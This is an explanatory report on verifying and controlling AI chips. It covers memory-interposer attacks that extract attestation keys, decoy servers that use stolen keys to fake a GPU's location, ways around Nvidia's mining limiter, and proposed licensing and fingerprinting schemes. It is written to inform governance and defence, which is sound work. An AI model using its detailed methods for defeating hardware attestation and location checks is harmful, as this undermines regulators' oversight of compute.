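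Even with an intact key, the host has some influence over the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia encrypts the contents of the commands that the driver sends to the GPU's control processor through shared memory, but leaves most of their metadata readable. A hostile host could change this metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. An owner could try this without an interposer, because the commands pass through the server's ordinary memory. The researchers recommended encrypting the metadata too, and reported their findings to Nvidia.

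### BadRAM, WireTap and Battering RAM

Three other attacks exploited the same memory. BadRAM, presented in 2025, needed only brief access to a memory module and about $10 of equipment. It made the module report a false size, so that two addresses led to the same physical location, which undermined the protection of AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD responded with firmware that looks for such duplicates at start-up. Battering RAM gets past this check because its interposer creates the duplicates after start-up. It let its inventors read and write SGX memory at will. WireTap, like TEE.fail, only observed memory traffic, and it recovered an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes. Battering RAM and WireTap both worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, and used interposers that cost between $50 and $1,000, according to the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025). TEE.fail extended the passive attack to DDR5, the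 type in current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

### The case for leaving physical attacks out

AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, and Intel still considers such attacks out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption through microcode, the part of a processor's internal logic that updates can alter. Servers already in use will therefore remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

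There is a reasonable case for this position. Intel and AMD sell these features mainly to cloud companies, whose buildings have guards, cameras and controlled entry. *Physical integrity* counts six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to get the equipment past all of them, fit it to an operating company's server and leave without anyone noticing or talking. Stronger memory encryption would also slow down every customer's work, including that of the many who trust their provider.

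The review also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks it is a mistake to use confidential computing to avoid trusting the host at all. She sees its real value as making it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data. A cloud company has no business reason to order thefts from its own customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions.

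### When the owner is the guard

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. In a cloud, these belong to the provider, the processor maker and the customer. With a monitored accelerator, the owner both runs the chip and controls the data. The regulator controls neither the building where the chip runs nor the data, but needs accurate information about both.

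The guards at the door would not stop an engineer from fitting an interposer on the employer's orders. Glaze's argument about whistleblowers partly holds for a company that wants to cheat covertly, since several employees would have to know. It is much weaker for a state that can order its engineers to keep quiet.

The owner also has the advantage on cost. A company with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If fitting an interposer and recovering the key took an hour per server, one technician could finish in about 31 working weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, *c* in the cost model would be $12.50 per GPU. If the company spent $1 million developing the attack and gained $5,000 per GPU, as in the earlier illustration, it would break even at about 200 GPUs.

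After recovering a key, the owner can remove the interposer and keep using the key. A later inspector would find no sign of tampering unless someone had sealed the server beforehand.

Revocation works only if someone discovers that a key has been stolen. The TEE.fail researchers set up a public bot that produced fake quotes with a genuine key. Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject these quotes, but a verifier with an old copy of the lists would still accept them. Intel knew what to revoke because the researchers had published their work. A hostile owner would not reveal the theft, and would have every reason to use each stolen key only for the server it came from.

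Some blockchain networks have already tried relying on attestation alone, letting anyone with a valid quote join, wherever the machine was. Participants in these networks could profit by cheating. Chuang and colleagues showed how a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could trade ahead of other users without detection. According to *Physical integrity*, every network that publicly responded to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had further controls on who could join or added them afterwards.

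### Lists of machines in known places

Many of these controls depend on knowing where a machine is or who holds it. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific processors known to be in physically secure places. A quote alone doesn't provide this information. Google, for example, publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual engineer points out that anyone could run it on a TDX machine in a basement and get a quote that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, include their own signatures.

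Proof of Cloud, an alliance formed by several blockchain projects, is building a register of machines whose locations are known. At the first level, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls the hardware in question. The second level would add a cryptographic check that links the TDX quote to a TPM, taken from an academic paper also called *Proof of Cloud* (2025). The third would add continuous monitoring. When *Physical integrity* appeared, only the first level was operating, and the public could not yet search the register.

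Intel is working on a signed alternative. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July, defines a statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. The cloud company or another manager of the machines signs the statement, and the verifier compares the identity in it with the one in the quote. In Intel's software, the statement is valid for five years by default, though the draft recommends shorter periods. Intel has released a first version of a tool that extracts the servers' identities for this process, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on the company's forum.

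An ownership statement helps a hospital that trusts Microsoft confirm that its data is on a Microsoft server, and it helps a regulator keep an inventory. But it cannot show that the owner has not tampered with the server, and a regulator who distrusts the owner gains little from the owner's signature. A linked TPM in the owner's building would also be vulnerable to the TPM attacks described earlier.

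A regulator could send its own witnesses, as Proof of Cloud does, but the owner could fit an interposer the morning after their visit without moving the server or changing its identity. Measuring signal delays could show roughly where the server is, but a server fitted with an interposer would still pass if it were in the right building. For a monitored accelerator, the register would need to be combined with something that keeps the owner out of the machine or reveals an intrusion, such as a sealed enclosure.

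### Stronger memory encryption

Intel offers an optional mode that checks the integrity of encrypted memory on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. Intel recommends this mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect the processor to the wrong memory. TEE.fail's interposer only reads memory traffic, so an integrity check has no change to detect.

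*SecDDR* (2022), a research design, changes the memory modules as well, giving each one a secret key and a certificate. At start-up, the processor would check the certificate and agree on a shared key with the module, and the two would use this key to authenticate their traffic. An interposer could then no longer alter messages or replay old ones unnoticed. To defeat an attacker who only listens, the processor would also have to encrypt the data differently on every write.

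Both changes require new hardware, and the makers must weigh them against speed. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel discontinued the personal-computer version of SGX, which resisted these attacks, partly because of its performance. It concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026, and proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines instead. For a regulator, that proposal has the same limitation as Intel's ownership statements.

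An accelerator maker could keep the important secrets out of the server's main memory. TEE.fail did not expose the GPU's fused key because the GPU signs internally. If the firmware that counts an accelerator's work also ran inside the GPU and signed its own totals, a stolen host key would not help the owner falsify them. The regulator still could not confirm which program had produced the work.

### Binding the GPU to its host

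With an H100 GPU, software on the host encrypts data and passes it through a shared buffer, which limits the link to about 4 gigabytes a second, according to NVIDIA. Blackwell, the next generation, supports a standard that lets a compatible processor bring the GPU directly into its TEE and encrypt the link in hardware. In its annual platform security report, Intel (2026) promotes its version, TDX Connect, for AI work. TDX Connect removes the slow buffer, so customers have a reason to adopt it even if they trust their provider.

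Intel says customers can also use a single service, offered jointly with Nvidia, to check the reports from both chips. Checking the reports together doesn't prove that the two chips are in the same machine. To prove that, the GPU would have to sign a statement about the session it shares with a particular host, and the host's quote would have to identify the same session.

Such a link would stop the simplest form of borrowing, in which the GPU's report comes from a machine that has no other part in the exchange. But it would not change how the processor encrypts its main memory, so an owner could still extract the host's key from that memory. The owner could then connect a genuine GPU to an unprotected host, set up a real session between them and use the key to sign a quote that falsely described the host as a confidential virtual machine.

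## Verifying where an AI chip is

A GPU's signed report identifies the chip and its firmware but does not reliably show which country the chip is in, and export controls depend on that location. The hostile owner in this case wants to run GPUs in China while official records still place them in another country, such as Malaysia. The leading proposal for detecting this is to measure how long each chip takes to respond to a query.

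### Evidence of smuggling

In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he later acknowledged to senators, on 3 December 2026, that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

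*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so these figures do not count individual chips. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power for AI. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. The rest of the median is an allowance for undetected smuggling, so it is much less certain.

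Some of the evidence comes from criminal cases, including the Super Micro indictment, which alleges the use of replica servers. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Charges aren't proof, but these fit the pattern that Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described to Transformer. A shell company or distributor legally imports GPUs into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of GPUs or as many as 10,000.

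A company that promised to keep its GPUs in Malaysia may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. Checks that rely on the buyer's records are therefore of little use, so regulators have looked for one based on a response from the chip itself.

### How delay limits distance

GPS works badly for locating a GPU whose owner wants to mislead others about where it is. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), GPS can be accurate to about three metres, but equipment costing about $200 can feed a receiver false signals. Satellite signals may also fail to reach the inside of a data centre. Nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi routers can locate a device to within 50 to 500 metres in a city, but the chip would need an antenna, and the owner could manipulate those signals too. IAPS considered these methods adequate only for owners who are very worried about being caught.

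It recommended measuring delay instead. Cryptographers call this *distance bounding*, and Stefan Brands and David Chaum described protocols for it in 1993. For a GPU, it works as follows:

1. A *landmark*, a server whose position the verifier knows, sends the GPU a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The GPU signs the nonce with its device key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to that particular GPU.

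If the exchange takes time *t* and the chip needs *t_chip* to produce its signature, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

*d ≤ c(t − t_chip) / 2*

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and no longer the cost of attacking a further device. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. If the exchange takes 12 milliseconds (ms) and signing takes 2 ms of that, the signal travelled for 10 ms, so the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km away. Light in glass fibre moves at about two thirds of that speed, so a chip connected by fibre is within about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, because a radio link is faster than fibre.

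The owner can easily make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, so a GPU in the next room could appear to be on another continent. The owner cannot make the chip look nearer, because it cannot sign a nonce before receiving it and no signal travels faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the device holding the key is close, but a slow reply leaves its location unknown.

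To show that a GPU is outside China, the verifier needs a landmark near the GPU's supposed location. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest large part of China. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply after a round-trip travel time of 12 ms, the chip is at most 1,800 km away and cannot be in China. Hanoi is only about 135 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 0.9 ms.

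The result is only as accurate as the figures the verifier puts into the formula. Suppose the verifier subtracts 20 ms for signing, but the owner finds a way to make the chip sign in 15 ms. The chip could then be up to 750 km farther away than the formula indicates. The verifier can prevent this by subtracting only the shortest physically possible signing time, or nothing at all, but this enlarges the area where the chip could be.

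The distance estimate also depends on how fast the verifier assumes data travels. Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so a verifier might find that a 10 ms exchange usually means a distance of 500 km. IAPS warns that an owner could get a faster connection by using *dark fibre*, spare cable that carries no other traffic. With a direct line, the chip could be 1,000 km away and still reply in 10 ms.

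Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested how well network delay locates rented machines. In one test, 30 landmarks could only place a machine in Bulgaria within 3,168 km of the nearest useful landmark, which ruled out New York and Tokyo but not Reykjavik. For a machine with a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, they used a much denser public network of measuring devices, and 168 of these placed it within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The best measurement was a round trip of 0.79 ms, which limits the distance by fibre to 79 km. They discarded one further device, which had reported an impossibly fast reply, probably because its registered position was wrong.

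### A decoy that holds the chip's key

Suppose the owner moves a GPU from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and leaves an ordinary server in its place. In the simplest attack, the server relays the regulator's nonce to Shenzhen and returns the GPU's signature. In the TEE.fail experiments, this kind of relay fooled the applications, which did not time the GPU's reply. It fails here because the round trip to Shenzhen adds at least 17 ms even at the full speed of light, and about 25 ms by direct fibre. The reply then arrives too late for the regulator to rule out China.

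But if the owner has extracted the GPU's device key, the server doesn't need to contact Shenzhen. It becomes a *decoy*:

1. The owner copies the key onto the server in Kuala Lumpur.
2. The landmark sends its nonce, and the server signs it immediately.
3. The landmark finds that the signature is valid and that the reply took less than 1 ms.
4. The regulator concludes that the GPU is within 150 km of the landmark, while it is actually working in Shenzhen.

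The formula's result is correct for the key, which is in Kuala Lumpur, but the regulator wrongly assumes that the GPU is still with the key.

TEE.fail extracted keys from servers, but not the key fused into a GPU. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think someone with physical access could extract that key with a focused ion beam or a laser-scanning microscope. But a smuggler, unlike a spy, needs the chip to survive the attack. If the attack ruins the chip, the key is useless to the smuggler because it can only fake the location of a GPU that no longer works.

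Even if every GPU has its own key, an owner who extracts the keys could use a single server to answer location checks for thousands of missing GPUs. The regulator could revoke the keys if it discovered the fraud, but the server's replies would look normal, and the owner would keep the real GPUs from signing anything that might reveal the duplicate keys. The most direct way to discover the fraud is to visit the building and look for the GPUs.

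### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by how its hardware behaves, so that a stolen key would not be enough to impersonate it. Their method is a physically unclonable function that runs as ordinary software. Parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and each records the number it reads. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which they reach the counter, so this order differs from one GPU to the next.

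A fingerprint that never changed would be as easy to copy as a serial number. The program therefore starts from a *seed*, a number that determines which parts of the GPU race and how long each waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a GPU is sold, somebody trustworthy runs the program on it with many seeds and stores the results. Later the verifier sends one of those seeds, times the reply and compares the fingerprint with the stored one.

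The researchers tested this on 24 rented H200s, a data-centre GPU from the same generation as the H100. They used two seeds and ran the program ten times per seed on each GPU, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the stored record and the other two as later checks. The closest record came from the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they ran two checks and used the better match, they identified the right GPU every time. Tee and Happel give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent for that result.

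These are good results, but 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs that the method could confuse, while a data centre with 10,000 GPUs has about 50 million. Also, nobody in the experiment tried to make one GPU imitate another.

The larger problem is time. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and this becomes *t_chip* in the distance formula. If the owner can make the program run 1 per cent faster, the saving is 29 ms, which corresponds to

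*300,000 × 0.029 / 2 = 4,350 km*

or 2,900 km by fibre. A server in Kuala Lumpur could then forward the seed to the GPU in Shenzhen and return a genuine fingerprint on time. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might gain time by rewriting the program or by overclocking, which means running the chip faster than its rated speed. To keep the error below 100 km by fibre, the verifier would need to know the shortest possible running time to within 1 ms, or about 0.03 per cent. A program that took 29 ms instead of 2.9 seconds would reduce the effect of a 1 per cent saving to about 44 km, but a shorter race would also produce less data for telling GPUs apart.

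Tee and Happel list other open questions. They do not know whether a fingerprint stays the same as a GPU ages or changes temperature, or after someone moves or restarts it. They developed the program by trial and error, without detailed knowledge of the GPU's internal design, and it would have to withstand repeated attempts to defeat it before anyone could rely on it. An owner might also learn to simulate a GPU well enough to predict its fingerprints.

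One proposal is to keep many different fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an owner who had defeated all the known ones would still face new ones. Somebody would have to run each program on every GPU before sale and keep the unused programs secret. Recording the fingerprints would also take a long time. A new seed every day for five years requires 1,825 seeds, and with eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, each program would need nearly 12 hours on each GPU. GPUs already in customers' hands left the maker's custody without being registered.

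Alpay and Alpay also combine a fingerprint with delay measurements. Their fingerprint records how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to reach different regions of memory. It barely changed during six hours of heavy use on one GPU, but they did not test whether it distinguishes two GPUs of the same model. They argue that the fingerprint prevents relaying because a substitute GPU cannot reproduce it. In their B200 test, however, they measured the delay to a network port on the host, while a separate program on the GPU produced the fingerprint. An owner could answer the delay measurements from a machine in Kuala Lumpur and run the fingerprint program on the GPU in Shenzhen. The method prevents this only if the verifier times the fingerprint itself, and then the fingerprint's running time is a problem again.

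### Pings, inspections and their cost

In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the main options by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability in *Tracking AI Chips*. Besides *pings*, the timed exchanges described above, the options included other ways of finding a chip's position, inventory software, video inspections, and inspections in which owners post their chips to an inspector. CSET concluded that the best system would combine pings with physical inspections.

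Pings cost less than inspections and can scale to many more chips, but they don't show why a reply is missing or slow, and a decoy can pass them. An inspector can see whether the GPUs are there but can visit only some of the sites. CSET therefore wants regulators to use pings to find leads and inspections to investigate them. A decoy that always answers on time produces no lead, so inspectors would also need to visit some sites where the ping replies look normal.

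CSET expects the system to help enforcement and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks its shortcomings have received too little attention. It estimates that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is close to the 44 km of the B200 test, and too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres. A ping also doesn't show who is using the chip, so GPUs in Malaysia will pass every location check even if a Chinese company is renting them over the internet.

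CSET recommends that one organisation be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This would help with shell companies, since the duty to report a missing GPU would remain even if its first buyer disappeared. The organisation could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls), the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET wants a certified third party to run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest, since a company that sells GPUs has a reason not to look hard for evidence that its customers are smuggling them.

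On cost, CSET calls the system "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, estimating that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The $1 million estimate must therefore be for a much smaller network or for existing servers, like the rented Google servers used in a demonstration with H100s.

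Even the highest of these figures, $12.5 million a year, comes to only $125 per GPU when spread over 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.4 per cent of the price of a $30,000 GPU. It excludes the cost of inspectors to follow up the leads, and BIS already has too few staff for its current work. Spending more on landmarks would not stop an owner who has extracted the keys. That would require spending on better key protection or more inspections.

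### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is about to decide whether to make such checks compulsory. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December 2026, includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip export measures. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed on 3 December. As of 9 December, the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days.

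The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism". Rehman points out that this phrase covers much more than timing. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, and one would be enough. Negotiators may have changed the wording since March, but in December Faisal described the measure similarly, as a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring.

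The committee also gave the Commerce Department more time than the original bill of May 2025 had allowed:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
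| Stronger mechanisms in new exports | Compulsory if found appropriate | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the Act passes in December 2026 on these terms, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, when many of the GPUs on sale today will be obsolete.

Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can have everything in place for the visit. Audits at short notice would be much harder to prepare for.

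The first requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law, so it does not oblige anyone to build a chip that resists a well-equipped laboratory. The reporting rule deals with hostile owners more directly. It would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country, and it covers attempts to disable or deceive the mechanism. But a company can report only the tampering it knows about, and a well-made decoy shows no signs of tampering.

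The Act doesn't require a chip to stop working when it fails a check. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill requires no mechanism that would hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The chip industry has opposed the measure. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another industry body, asked the House committee to reconsider requirements they called "burdensome". They wanted a review of technical feasibility before any legislation, and warned that tracking might cost too much without achieving its goals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia told him they were feasible.

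Foster sponsored the bill and was describing a private conversation, so his account alone is weak evidence. Nvidia's own tracking product is better evidence that tracking is feasible. The industry's doubt that tracking would achieve its goals is harder to dismiss, because CSET also found serious limits in what pings can show.

### Nvidia's tracking software

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software lets customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs and provides records for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It estimates location from communication delays and operating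 data that servers send, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

The software is free and open source (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers can see what it collects, which should reassure those who worry about spying, but a hostile owner can also rewrite it to send false data from the host. The useful evidence is therefore the data the GPU itself signs and the response times that outside servers measure. According to Voltgrid News, the software supports signed reports only from the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the older H100s and H200s.

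Nvidia had not announced when the requirement would start or what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia's main leverage is over future sales. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. A buyer with a reputation and a growing data centre will probably cooperate for the same reason. A shell company that plans to exist for six months has little reason to care about future sales, and the eventual user in China never deals with Nvidia.

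The Commerce Department is dealing with remote use separately. In November it issued rules requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting GPUs there. Nvidia plans to apply these rules worldwide. Enforcing the rules requires identifying the customers, which delay measurements cannot do.

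### When a chip stops answering

An owner who has not extracted the keys can still avoid a bad result by disconnecting the GPU from the landmarks, and the GPU can still train models offline. IAPS counts a chip that has stopped reporting, or has never reported, as suspicious. But a missing report shows only that the verifier has no current evidence of where the chip is. The chip may have failed, be in storage, or be kept on an isolated network for security.

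How suspicious it is depends on how often honest owners' chips are silent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator monitors 10,000 GPUs, of which smugglers have moved 100 to China and disconnected them. At any time, 2 per cent of the other 9,900 are silent for ordinary reasons, which makes 198. A silent GPU then has a chance of

*100 / (100 + 198) ≈ 34 per cent*

of being in China. If the regulator waits a month and honest owners get all but 10 of their GPUs back online, the chance rises to 100 / 110, or about 91 per cent. The March version of the Act leaves room for such a delay by allowing a "reasonable time" for someone to verify or repair the mechanism before the duty to report applies.

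The waiting period also gives a smuggler a month to move the GPUs and close the company. Afterward, the owner can claim that the GPUs broke or were stolen. A dead GPU cannot sign a nonce, so an inspector checking the claim can examine only the board and its serial number, and the board could be a replica. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring owners to hand over dead GPUs for examination before buying replacements.

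Patterns across many chips are more informative. IAPS expects regulators to prefer monitoring groups, such as all the GPUs that one customer bought or one shipping company carried. If 500 GPUs from a single buyer stop responding in the same week and do not resume, separate hardware failures are unlikely to be the cause. A power cut or network fault might be, but those usually end within days, and an inspector can check for them. The regulator can then refuse further exports to that buyer and investigate the distributor, although the 500 GPUs may already be in use in China.

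## Licences and usage limits built into the chip

Location checks only report where a GPU is, so one that stops responding to them can still train models. A limit built into the chip would apply even when nobody was monitoring it. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards with a limit on one kind of work, but within 15 months owners could bypass it completely on most of the card models.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

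In 2021, people could earn money by using graphics cards to *mine* the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant computing huge numbers of hashes. GPUs do this well, and miners were buying the cards that gamers wanted. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the driver for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card would detect specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the card's hash rate, the number of hashes per second, by about half. Nvidia also launched separate cards for miners, without display outputs, so the limit divided its customers into two markets.

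Miners had a financial reason to remove the limit. An unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit, according to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. At the list price of $329, the card would pay for itself in 66 days. At half the hash rate it would take 132 days, or longer if the electricity bill didn't also halve. Removing the limit was worth at least $2.50 a day per card, or $25,000 a day to someone with 10,000 cards.

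Nvidia told reporters that the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining was "not just a driver thing", because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware had to complete a secure handshake (Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*). Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia released a test driver without the complete limiter. The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's signature. It had no expiry date, and too many people had copies for Nvidia to withdraw it. It did less damage than it might have because it ran only on Windows and industrial miners preferred Linux.

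From late May 2021, Nvidia added the limiter to newly made cards in three more powerful models. In August a new version of a mining program restored up to 70 per cent of their full speed (Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner*). Another program then split the workload, using about 30 per cent of the card's capacity for Ethereum and the other 70 per cent for a second currency (PC Gamer's *Nvidia GPU mining limiter 100% dodged by mining two cryptocurrencies at once*).

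In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that removed the limit on most cards, and soon afterwards it restored 90 per cent of full speed on cards with the newest limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which left the limiter without a purpose, and Nvidia dropped it about a month later (PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*).

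The limiter reduced miners' profits for more than a year, though by less and less. But every way around it was software that anyone could download, so in the cost model from the first section, *c*, the cost of opening each further device, was close to zero. The owner of 10,000 cards didn't have to handle any of them physically. The limiter also had to distinguish forbidden from permitted work, and the owner could change the work.

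### A permit for a quantity of computation

Most proposals for AI chips avoid the second problem by limiting all work equally. In *offline licensing*, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a chip operates only if it has a licence to do so. The version in Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works as follows:

1. The chip generates a nonce, and the owner passes it to the issuer, which might be a regulator.
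2. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key. If the licence is valid and matches the nonce, the chip adds a set quantity of computation to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence.

The chip generates a new nonce for each licence, so the owner can't use a licence twice. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since the owner can carry the nonce and the licence on a storage device.

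This arrangement is a dead man's switch, in which the chip stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission. Petrie chose it because an issuer cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a way for governments or international bodies to pause chips already in service. Ansari describes a milder version by RAND that would reduce an unlicensed GPU to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

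The number of clock cycles a licence allows determines how quickly the issuer can stop a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives an example licence for 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. If the issuer stopped renewing the licences of a smuggled GPU, the GPU would halt within six days of continuous use. The regulator would no longer have to work out why a chip had stopped reporting, because the chip would soon stop working anyway.

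However, a licence doesn't show where the chip is. A smuggler in Shenzhen could send nonces to a shell company in Malaysia, which could request the licences as if it still had the GPUs. The issuer could stop the GPUs by refusing further licences, but only after someone discovered, through an inspection or a timed location check, that they were missing.

### Counters, firmware or blocks across the chip

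The cheapest way to measure a chip's work is to use the performance counters it already has. Ansari lists counters on the H100 for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power use. New logic would compare a count with the licensed maximum. But these counters are debugging tools that firmware can access, so an owner who controlled the firmware could falsify them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner and suggests them for domestic regulation of cooperative data centres. For international agreements, Ansari prefers a separate guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure.

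A second possibility is to put the whole licensing system in firmware, as Petrie proposed in 2024. The GPU would need to check its firmware's signature at start-up, refuse older versions and have some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six months, and that Nvidia could then send the firmware to GPUs already in use.

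This design uses numbered licences instead of nonces. Each licence is for one chip, and the chip accepts only a number higher than the last one it used. It has to record that number permanently, for example by burning fuses, and it may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If it had 100 and burned one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. Owners could save up unused licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing it more.

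A mistake like the one Nvidia made with its mining limiter could defeat this approach. Petrie's design blocks old firmware with a counter that stores the lowest permitted version and can only go up. But the driver Nvidia released by mistake was new and properly signed, and GPU firmware with a similar flaw would pass both the version and signature checks. Nvidia could issue a corrected version and raise the counter, but a hostile owner would refuse to install it. The regulator couldn't respond by withholding licences, because the faulty firmware would run without them.

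Owners would also have to accept the original update. Petrie suggests requiring this for the warranty or for easier approval of future purchases but, as with Nvidia's tracking software, that would not persuade a smuggler to install it.

Petrie's 2025 design puts the limit into the chip's circuits instead. Thousands of small *security blocks*, spread across the chip, would each hold their own allowance and check their own licences. Each would also do a simple job that the chip can't work without, such as addition or routing data, and would stop when its allowance ran out. The owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the work they do, whereas an attacker usually has to find only one gap in a defence.

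The blocks would take up little room. Petrie estimates that one needs about 9,000 logic gates to check a signature, or roughly 40,000 transistors in total. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

*10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent*

This estimate treats every transistor as taking up the same area and leaves out the wiring between the blocks, but even several times the estimated area would be a small part of the chip.

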